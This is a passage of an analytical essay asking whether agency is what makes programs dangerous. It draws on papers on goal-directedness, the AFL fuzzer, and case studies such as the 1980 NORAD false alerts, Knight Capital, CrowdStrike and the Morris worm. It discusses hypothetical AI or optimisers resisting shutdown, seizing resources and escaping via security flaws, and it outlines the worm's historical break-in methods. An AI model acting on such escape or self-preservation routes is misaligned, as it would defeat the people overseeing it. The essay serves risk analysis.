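
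*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as any agent could, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

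0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only a tenth of the time. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. This shift in its decision rule is the sign of an agent.

A random generator fails the test because it would emit the same mixture of bytes whatever effect they had. AFL seems to pass, at least while it is running. If the tester replaces the JPEG decoder with a GIF decoder, different inputs reach new code, so AFL ends up sending different files.

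Whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary, though. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same of many AI systems, because the training process adapts to its environment but the trained system usually doesn't once training has stopped. By the same reasoning, AFL is an agent during a run, but the files it leaves behind are not.

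During a run, AFL adapts to the different effects its inputs have on the coverage record, but like the thermostat, it doesn't adapt when the record no longer measures what the tester thinks it measures. If a fault made familiar code look new in the record, AFL would keep collecting useless files indefinitely.

AFL also fits only part of the definition of an agent used here. It changes its actions when circumstances change. But it can't predict what an untried file will do and has to run the file to find out, so it is a stretch to say that it chooses a file because of its expected effect.

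*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) raises several problems with the Kenton test. The test relies on "mechanism variables", which represent the rules that determine other variables, such as the mouse's decision rule. But researchers can describe the same situation with or without these variables, and the test finds an agent in only one of the two descriptions. It also assumes that some variables represent an agent's utilities (how much it values different outcomes). Finally, the test gives a yes-or-no answer, while MacDermott and colleagues think goal-directedness comes in degrees.

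Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much a proposed goal helps to predict a system's choices. For each level of success at the goal, they consider the most random behaviour that achieves it, and they use whichever level predicts the system best. They then compare this prediction with the assumption that every option is equally likely. For a choice among *N* options, the score in bits is the average of

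log₂(probability that the goal model gives to the actual choice) − log₂(1/*N*).

A generator that emits every byte value with equal probability scores zero for every goal, because no prediction of its output can be more accurate than uniform guessing.

AFL's score depends on which decision is measured. Its choice of a random change scores zero, as the generator's does. The goal "reach as much code as possible with as few files as possible" predicts almost perfectly whether AFL keeps or discards a file, so that choice scores close to log₂(1) − log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. For the goal "stay switched on", the same choice scores about zero, because keeping a file makes practically no difference to whether anyone stops the fuzzer. AFL can thus be as goal-directed as possible about coverage in this decision without being directed at its own survival.

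*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the MacDermott definition has conceptual and technical problems, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead. AFL gives that criticism some support, since its score ranges from zero to the maximum depending on which decision and goal the observer picks. This may not matter so much for judging danger, because it is more useful to know that AFL scores about zero for the goal of staying switched on than to have a single number for how much of an agent it is.

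### Twitching as a goal

Another way to show that a program is an agent would be to find something it maximises. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. By a well-known theorem in decision theory, anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if they were maximising the average value of such a function. Some people concluded from this that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have to pursue goals.

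Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this proves far too little. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains his argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches at random maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact twitches it made and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* notes that the same construction works for every object in the universe.

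In the discussion of Shah's post, the example became a random number generator connected to a robot's motors, which is more or less a blind fuzzer with limbs. One participant worried that a robot that valued twitching might seize resources so that it could keep twitching. In reply, another participant offered a utility function that gives a twitch at time *t* a value of 1/3ᵗ. All the later twitches put together are then worth

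1/3ᵗ⁺¹ + 1/3ᵗ⁺² + … = ½ × 1/3ᵗ,

or half as much as the present one. A robot with this function never gains by skipping a twitch now to protect its future twitches. It maximises its utility perfectly just by twitching, and it has no reason to interfere with its off switch.

Some utility function will always fit a program's behaviour, so finding one that fits AFL's doesn't show that AFL is dangerous, or even that it is an agent. For a random generator, we may only be able to write the function down after the run. If the generator has emitted a million bytes, the function has to list all of them, and it still won't help predict the next one.

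The *Comment* accepts Shah's point that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, but argues that a system will seem goal-directed if it is a good idea to model it as a maximiser. The approach of Orseau and colleagues makes this more precise. In the most general version of their test, a goal's starting weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so a goal that merely lists a million bytes of behaviour has almost no starting weight. The MacDermott measure needs a similar restriction. A broken generator that emits only zeros is harmless, but it would get the top score of 8 bits per byte for the goal "emit zeros".

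Shah suggests looking at what a system does in new circumstances. He imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses equally well. The first works out its moves from the rules, while the second looks them up in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly while the second plays terribly, so only the first looks as if it is trying to win.

On this comparison, AFL does well with a new target but not with a tester trying to turn it off. The usual worry about agents is that their skill at pursuing their goals would also carry over to situations where someone tries to turn them off.

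AI Impacts points out that the case for worrying about advanced AI doesn't need the theorem. It can start from the claim that highly competent goal-directed systems would be better than people at achieving goals, so a mismatch between their goals and ours would be a serious risk. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what kind of goal-directedness is enough to create the risk.

### Searching a program and searching the world

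In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a system that would model the world without any concept of itself, and argued that it would be safe. When readers doubted this, he explained in the discussion what kind of optimisation he thought was dangerous, drawing a distinction that may help here.

A rock does useful things no more often than chance. An evolving population of bacteria also starts at chance, but it tends to repeat whatever works. People do useful things more often than chance from the first attempt, because they can plan.

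Byrnes also separates what happens inside a computation from what happens in the outside world. AlphaGo and chess programs plan only within their games, so they can't plan to take over the power grid to avoid being switched off. A program that combines planning with a model of the outside world can search for a sequence of real events that leads to its goal. Byrnes thinks this may be the only really dangerous kind of optimisation, though he says he isn't sure.

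In these terms, AFL belongs with the bacteria. It repeats what works, judged only by the coverage record inside the computer. It has no world model that could include a tester, a power cable or another machine. Its runs have effects outside the computation, such as heat and worn-out disks, but AFL doesn't select files for those effects.

One commenter replied that evolution has no world model either. It doesn't plan, yet it has produced organisms that protect themselves and gather resources, and eventually human beings. So perhaps trial and error is dangerous if it goes on long enough.

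When Byrnes asked for a software example, the commenter described a program that tries to fill its memory with zeros. After filling its own memory, it stumbles on a security flaw that lets it write zeros elsewhere on the machine. It then stumbles on the network, finds that certain messages make other computers send back lots of zeros, and floods the internet with traffic. After a few more accidents, it generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The commenter admits that this would take a lot of luck, but thinks we shouldn't underestimate how lucky a powerful optimiser can be.

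The four-byte marker gives some idea of how much luck this would take. Trial and error can get through a long series of steps if each step is small and brings an immediate gain. But half of a working attack on another computer usually produces no extra zeros, so the search would usually have to find the whole attack at once, as it does when a program checks all four bytes of the marker together. The attack may be hundreds of bytes long, and a failed attempt might crash the program and end the search. So the early part of the story, where the program overwrites some memory it shouldn't, is fairly believable, but the later parts are much less so.

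Evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and a small improvement in survival could help an organism immediately. More importantly, evolution selected for survival itself, as can also happen with programs that copy themselves. AFL selects for coverage. Survival has a small effect, because a file that kills the fuzzer before AFL can save it never enters the queue. This unintentionally biases the queue slightly towards files that leave AFL running. But it only excludes files that stop the fuzzer by accident, and gives AFL no way to stop a person from switching it off.

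Still, optimisation inside a computation can have effects that its designers didn't expect. A participant in the discussion of Shah's post recalled an experiment in which programs evolved to play noughts and crosses against one another. One of them made the board so large that its opponents crashed. It could win this way without any model of computer memory, because making the board bigger was a small change and a crashed opponent can't win. AFL could presumably find something similar if a fault in the machine registered as new coverage.

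### Strong optimisation without much danger

AFL counts against the idea that strong optimisation is dangerous in itself. It produces files that would almost never occur by chance, yet the most serious warnings in its documentation are about damaged hardware and lost data. People could use the crashes it finds to break into other systems, but they would be choosing that goal and doing much of the remaining work themselves.

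AFL optimises strongly only in a very narrow area. A program's danger depends on what it optimises for and what it can affect, as well as on how strongly it optimises. If someone replaced AFL's coverage record with a count of the computers on which it could run commands, and connected it to the internet, it would be much more worrying, even though its cycle would be no more sophisticated and it would still get no partial signal from attacks that work only when complete.

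AFL also raises problems for the argument that agency is what makes a program dangerous. Premise 4 is false as stated, because a program that makes random changes can still adapt to obstacles if it keeps the changes that work. Premise 3 has a problem whether or not AFL is an agent. If it is, as the Kenton test suggests, then some agents are about as dangerous as an ordinary household appliance. If it isn't, then a system can adapt to obstacles without being an agent.

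A defender of the argument could reply that Premise 1 is about people who are trying to stop the harm, whereas AFL gets past checks inside a program that a tester has prepared for it. AFL doesn't adapt to people at all. If the tester deletes the queue or unplugs the computer, that doesn't register as new coverage, so AFL can't learn to prevent it. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, which now depends on whether a program adapts to the people opposing it. A program could do that by predicting what they will do, or without any predictions, if their attempts to stop it determine which versions survive.

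## Faulty programs wired to dangerous systems

Premise 1 holds that a catastrophe needs harm that persists against people trying to stop it. The main objection is that a program with no goals could do terrible damage if it controlled a system that can do its harm before anyone can oppose it. Whether the program adapts to its opponents matters less in that case. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, and in June 1980 a computer fault set part of the American nuclear force moving.

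### Zeros and twos

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watched for missiles from an underground post in Colorado. Its computers combined reports from satellites and radars and sent the results to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a reserve command centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

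NORAD constantly sent test messages over the lines to check that they were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component began replacing the zeros with other numbers, which turned the tests into warnings of a mass attack, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress.

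*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, traces the fault to one integrated circuit in the device that formatted NORAD's results as messages. The circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s in random positions, and which command posts received them was also random. The chip cost 46 cents, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records with commentary.

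In the usual binary codes, changing a single bit turns a 0 into a 2. If the missile count has four digits and each is either 0 or 2, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible counts, and all but 0000 indicate an attack. NORAD's own system had already written everything in the warning message except the number, whereas a blind generator would have had to produce the whole message by chance.

The false counts first appeared on 28 May, for six seconds, and nobody acted on them. On 3 June they came and went for about half an hour. The table follows Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

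| Time after the first false display | On the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | SAC: 2 missiles, then 200 | SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC: 2,020 | |
| 12 minutes and after | Pentagon: 200, then 220, all shown as having already landed | The duty officer called a conference of the command posts, then a more senior one; Pacific Command launched its airborne command post |
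| 32 minutes | | The senior conference ended |
| 33 minutes | | SAC ended its alert |

The human procedures, once started, continued after the fault had ended. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days later, the aircraft meant to carry the president in a nuclear war taxied into position for take-off. By then the false count had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the officer in charge told the crew to wait. Pacific Command's aircraft did take off and stayed in the air for several hours. Hart and Goldwater report that it left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

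NORAD then tried to reproduce the error by running its computers in the same configuration. It succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's screens showed 2,000 missiles. Programmers had installed a change to catch the error, but it didn't work straight away. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that some bomber crews started their engines again, though the president's aircraft stayed where it was. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

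The explanation about random 2s may be a little too simple. The Department of Defense memo also reports counts of 9,000 at the reserve centre on 28 May and 6 at the Pentagon on 6 June, and changing zeros to 2s cannot produce either number.

### Why the alerts went no further

NORAD's screens stayed clear throughout because their data didn't pass through the faulty device. The satellites and the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that no sensor detected anything.

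Hart and Goldwater found that the staff at every post had judged within minutes that the warning was false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were receiving very different numbers.

A saboteur with the same access would probably have avoided the last two mistakes by sending every post a believable report of an attack, and would have looked for a way to deal with the sensors. The chip had no agency and did neither. This didn't prevent the alert, but it made the alert much easier to recognise as false.

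Separate sources of data help a lot if they fail independently. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications fault might send out false information two or three times a year. Suppose this happens three times a year, for half an hour each time, and suppose that the displays fed directly by the sensors fail just as often, for unrelated reasons. Two such failures overlap if they start within half an hour of each other, before or after, so the expected number of overlaps in a year is

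3 × 3 × (1 hour / 8,766 hours) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand years. Even then, both displays would have to show attacks that looked alike.

The calculation fails if one cause can affect several displays at once. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live computers. That time the false attack appeared on NORAD's own screens as well as those at SAC and the Pentagon, and only the sensors contradicted it. Ten fighters and the president's emergency aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. NORAD had earlier asked for an isolated computer for testing, but the National Security Archive's records show that it didn't get the money. After the false alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to GAO.

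The June alerts led to simpler repairs. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the false reports but that they had not stopped.

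### How close the alerts came to war

Hart and Goldwater say that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. Starting the engines was meant to keep the bombers from being destroyed on the ground, and sending them to attack would have required many further steps by senior civilians and officers. In *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo to Carter, Brown (1980) also writes that the right people recognised that the warning was false within two or three minutes, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

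"No chance" seems too strong. Hart and Goldwater list four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when an alarm reached the second of three stages, the senior conference. None had ever reached the third, which brings in the president. But even if each of the four had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the third stage, the probability that none would was 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Four successes are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards always work. The separate sensor data are better evidence, because they explain how the staff could judge the alarms correctly.

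According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured than Brown. He thought officers might have been readier to believe the false warning, and might have launched the bombers, if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. Brown's assurance also covered only the American side. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to the American alert with one of their own, a defense official would not rule it out.

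There was also little time to catch the error. The former CIA director Robert Gates recounts in his memoirs that Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report an attack, first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to phone the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation, so even a false alarm recognised in two or three minutes left little time to spare.

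The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* argues that a country with such short decision times may avoid disaster for a while, but that the chance of one grows the longer it relies on them. An illustrative annual risk of 1% would give a 33% chance of at least one disaster in 40 years. The organisation cites William Perry, another former defense secretary, who wants governments to take nuclear missiles off prompt-launch status. This would reduce the danger from faulty chips even if the chips failed just as often.

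### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, traded directly on the market, whereas at NORAD people stood between the faulty output and the weapons. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how several small errors combined.

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to make Power Peg stop once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for something else. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight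 servers.

On 1 August, orders with the switch set to "yes" reached that server and turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. From 212 customer orders, the software produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and about $3.15 billion in short positions. It lost more than $460 million.

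Knight's staff had great difficulty stopping the program, even though it did nothing to resist them, because they didn't know what was wrong. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned, and its technology team was looking for the fault while orders were still going out.

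Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic cut-off would have been far more useful than a better understanding of the program. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) announced as its first case under the rule requiring such controls.

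In this case, harm persisted while people were trying to stop it, even though the program did not adapt, because the program was fast and the people were confused. The harm was much too small to be a catastrophe, but its persistence is still a problem for the agency argument, according to which only adaptive systems reliably produce such persistence.

### A faulty update and a moving arm

Harm can also continue after people have removed its cause. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Its software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the update contained a rule that checked 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and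 Windows crashed. Tests had missed the mismatch because earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st place.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines but enough to disrupt airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's delivery system had sent the faulty file to each of those computers, whereas a worm would have spread by copying itself.

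Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Many that had received it crashed every time they started, often before they could download the correction, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the faulty file by hand. The file was hard to remove because it had broken the machines people would normally have used to remove it, not because it could resist deletion.

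A much smaller accident shows how little a program has to do to cause harm. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in SP 800-82, its guide to industrial control system security. Someone ran a ping sweep on a live network that controlled nine-foot robot arms. A ping sweep sends a short message to each address on a network to find out which devices answer. One arm, whose controller had been on standby, swung 180 degrees. The guide also reports that a ping sweep in a chip factory made a control system hang and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

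A ping contains no instruction to move anything, and on an office network it would normally be harmless. Unlike deliberate random testing, the sweep wasn't meant to find faults. The arm swung only once, and anyone could have stopped the sweep by closing the program, but a person standing next to the arm could still have been hurt.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought investigators paid too much attention to the broken part or the careless operator, and too little to how the whole system was arranged.

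*Interactive complexity* means that failures in separate parts can combine in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. *Tight coupling* means that each step quickly causes the next, leaving little chance for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in such systems. He calls them "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, not because they are common.

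Knight's trading system fits the theory well. Moving the counter did no harm for seven years, and reusing the switch would have done none if the technician had updated all eight servers. Combined with the incomplete update, these two changes caused a fault that nobody had imagined, in a system that made 1,500 trades a second.

Perrow also warns that safety measures can cause accidents, because they add parts that can interact. NORAD sent its test messages to make sure that a real warning would get through, and the false warning went out in those messages. NORAD's search for the fault then set off another alert.

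Sagan treats the NORAD alerts as normal accidents and criticises officials for blaming a 46-cent chip. That criticism seems fair, but the NORAD system wasn't tightly coupled throughout. A number on a screen led to bombers with their engines running in less than two minutes, on one duty officer's order. An attack would also have had to involve conferences, confirmation and the president, and the false alarm stopped in this looser stage. When SAC told its officers to check the sensors before alerting the bombers, it loosened the first stage too.

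But loosening has a drawback, because a real attack would also leave very little time. Hart and Goldwater worried that stray data just before a real attack might confuse the staff. Brown worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a true one.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, since almost any system looks complex after an accident and there is no agreed way to measure complexity beforehand. Still, it explains how harm can build up faster than the people in charge can respond, even when nothing is working against them. In the simplest case, total harm is the rate of harm times the time until someone stops it. An agent that resists lengthens that time. A tightly coupled system can do as much harm by raising the rate, and a complex one can lengthen the time by making the fault hard to find.

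### The program or the wiring

A defender of the agency explanation can reply that the danger in all these cases came from the connected system. In a shop's till, the faulty chip would have produced only a wrong price. The ping sweep was dangerous only because of the arm, and Power Peg only because Knight had connected it to the stock market. A fuzzer's danger also depends on what it is connected to, but an agent may have a reason to look for connections that nobody gave it.

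This account is good for deciding which programs to worry about before anyone knows where they will run, but less good for explaining what can cause a catastrophe. If the false alarm had led to a nuclear war, a large part of humanity might have died, even though the chip had no goal. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes, so much of the damage would have occurred before anyone could organise against it. Premise 1 is therefore false as a claim about all catastrophes.

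In 1980 a nuclear war would have needed people who believed the warning and chose to retaliate, and those people are agents. But if human agency counts, we can no longer use the argument to tell which programs are dangerous. A person also wired the light switch to the bomb, and the switch is just as dangerous to the next person who turns on the light.

The human role can also be reduced. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system from the 1980s that could launch a nuclear strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders. The process still included a few officers in a bunker. Without them, faulty sensors and broken communications together could have started a war that nobody had decided to start.

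Replacing the officers with a more capable program wouldn't necessarily help. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that if governments had trusted AI with launch decisions during Cold War crises, a system trained on the doctrines of the time might have chosen to launch. One bad judgement would make such a system dangerous if people acted on it at once, even if the system didn't want power or resist being switched off.

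So a program without agency can cause a catastrophe if it controls something destructive enough and nobody can intervene in time. Very few connections meet both conditions, and people have to make them. The chip, the trading software, the faulty update and the ping sweep couldn't extend their own access, so the harm they could do depended on what people had already connected. That limit is much weaker for a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

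## Programs that copy themselves

A worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines. The Morris worm extended its own access in November 1988, spreading from one computer in the early evening to thousands by the next morning, mostly at American universities and research laboratories. The harm from a worm persists if new copies appear faster than people can delete old ones. According to premise 2, only a system that adapts to obstacles reliably produces such harm.

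### How the Morris worm spread

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm for two makes of computer running UNIX. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that each copy listed the machines its host could reach and tried several ways into them. On many machines, the mail program had a debugging option that let a sender run commands. Another program, which gave out information about users, reserved 512 bytes for each request but didn't check the request's length, and the worm overran that space by sending 536 bytes. The worm also guessed passwords, using people's names, a list of 432 words and finally the dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. The worm could also enter machines that let in anyone already logged in on a machine they trusted.

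Once a copy got in, it sent over a 99-line program that fetched the rest of the worm. The new copy then started its own search.

The worm's capability came from Morris, who had worked out the necessary 536 bytes in advance. Random tests also exposed a bug of this kind, and Miller and colleagues thought other bugs they found might become security holes.

### One copy in seven

The worm had a rule that should have limited the number of copies on each machine. A new copy looked for another one on the same machine, and if it found one, a random draw decided which of the two would quit. But one copy in seven, also chosen at random, skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Spafford suggests Morris may have added this exception in case someone set up a fake worm to make the real ones quit. He thinks the exception was probably the main reason machines became overloaded. The University of Pennsylvania,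 whose machines weren't vulnerable, logged 210 infection attempts in 12 hours. A vulnerable machine that received 210 copies would have ended up with about 30 permanent ones.

Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found more faults in the rule. A copy that was due to quit kept running until it had collected its targets and tried simple passwords. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, only one could register as the copy that later arrivals would check with, and the others kept running unchecked. The check could also time out on a busy machine, which left more copies running and added to the load.

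At the University of Utah, a measure of computer load that was normally below 10 at night rose to 100. Princeton's main computer crashed. These problems led people to notice the worm, and Eichin and Rochlis regard the faulty rule for limiting copies as critical to its failure. A system with the goal of keeping the worm running would have kept the number of copies down, but no copy could account for how the others affected its chances of survival.

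### How many machines the worm reached

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers. GAO (1989) told Congress that it had "reportedly" infected up to that many. Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT, explain where the number came from. While the worm was still spreading, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Journalists applied the 10%, which was "a pure guess", to the whole internet and got 6,000.

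Spafford estimates that the worm infected fewer than 5% of machines, or fewer than 3,000, but doesn't explain how he reached that figure. It is hard to reconcile with a report from Stanford that the worm had reached most of the UNIX machines on campus, of which there were apparently about 2,500. If that is right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infected machines. The total could plausibly be from about 2,000 to 6,000.

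The cost is even less certain. According to the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, an industry association claimed $96 million in damage, which Cornell's commission of enquiry dismissed as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". Most informed observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000.

### How people stopped it

Keith Bostic, a programmer at Berkeley, sent out the first fix about 13 hours after the worm's release, closing its route through the mail program. He also suggested renaming the compiler, which each new copy of the worm needed. Staff at Purdue University found that machines with the repaired mail program became infected again.

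Purdue then found a simple defence: creating a folder called `sh` where the worm put its temporary files. The worm needed to create a file with that name. Morris had planned for an existing *file* called `sh` that couldn't be deleted, in which case the worm used a different name. But the commands that Spafford reproduces don't check for a folder, so the worm failed every time. A very small change would have got round this, but none of the worm's thousands of copies could make it.

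The worm slowed the response by accident. Overloaded machines delayed mail, and many sites shut down their mail service to keep the worm out, which also blocked the instructions for removing it. Morris phoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with three steps for stopping the worm, but it took more than a day to reach most people. Morris hadn't included a way to switch the worm off, so even if he had changed his mind, it made little difference.

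GAO says people had removed the worm from most sites after two days. Network monitors still recorded infection attempts in early December, a month after the release. As far as GAO could tell, the worm did no permanent damage, though with a few changes it could have done a great deal.

The worm isn't a clean case of harm without agency, because Morris planned for opposition. It deleted its own files, used the name of an ordinary command shell and restarted itself every few minutes so that no single process looked suspicious. But Morris did all his planning before the release. After that, the worm lasted because it copied itself, and it would have spread in the same way without any further action from him.

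### When copies outnumber removals

Suppose that each copy makes *R* further copies, on average, before someone removes it. After *g* generations, the expected number of copies in the latest generation is

*R*ᵍ.

The expected number of copies grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, whether or not anything in the process has a goal. If *R* is 2, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten generations. If *R* is 0.9, the expected number after ten generations is 0.35, and the line produces an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 copies in total, including the first, before it dies out.

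Copying can let a fixed program keep doing harm while people try to stop it. At MIT's Statistics Center, staff couldn't get rid of the worm because their machines kept reinfecting one another. As long as *R* stays above 1, new copies more than replace the ones people delete.

It also explains why people can win without finding every copy. For a worm,

*R* = *c* × *s*,

where *c* is the number of machines that a copy would infect if all of them were vulnerable, and *s* is the share that actually are. If *c* is 20, the worm starts to die out once fewer than one machine in 20 is vulnerable. Deleting copies sooner also helps, because it lowers *c*. The worm itself lowers *s* as it runs out of new machines, so growth can't continue at the same rate for long. The Morris worm never got beyond the internet, even though there were gateways to other networks.

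### Replicators from random bytes

A person wrote the Morris worm, but self-copying programs can also appear by chance. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. In this version, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and some of these copy a byte from one place to another.

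In each round, the simulation joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single 128-byte program, and then separated the halves. A program could therefore overwrite itself or its partner. The simulation did not score programs or require them to pass a test.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, copies of a self-replicating program took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one string compress much better than random bytes.

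The simulation normally also changed a few bytes at random. Takeovers were about as common without these mutations, and slightly more common (about 50%) when there were no mutations and the pairings followed a fixed pattern. Takeovers occurred in 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted only 128 rounds, which suggested that the starting programs rarely included a successful replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another, not from random initialisation or mutation.

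Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a direct test for replicators. It runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and continues for five generations to see how much of the program survives. The test let them detect a replicator when it first appeared, even if it died out before spreading.

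| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with one useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last two methods rely on people who know which bytes are useful, so they aren't entirely blind. Still, random sampling alone finds replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had found some earlier by random search among programs in another language. According to Knierim and colleagues, a replicator can appear without interaction but needs it to take over.

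The two sets of results fit together fairly well, although the main experiments used slightly different versions of the language. If one random program in 29 million is a replicator, about 4.5 in every 1,000 soups should contain one at the start. But a replicator can easily be lost early, for instance when its partner overwrites it. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a handwritten replicator into the soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. So about one short run in 1,000 should succeed from its starting programs alone, compared with the three observed, and replicators that appear during the run could account for the difference.

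A chance of one in 29 million is about the same as that of guessing three particular bytes, which is well within reach of a blind generator. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, took 60 bytes. In a variant they designed, 25 were enough, but even there no replicator appeared after billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a blind generator would need about 10⁶⁰ tries. Both languages could support replicators once someone supplied one, so the difficulty was getting the first one.

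This is the closest that random bytes come to acquiring persistence, but the simulation helped a great deal by running every program, whatever its contents, and letting it overwrite its partner. To spread between real computers, a random string would need to contain something like Morris's break-in methods as well as the instructions for copying.

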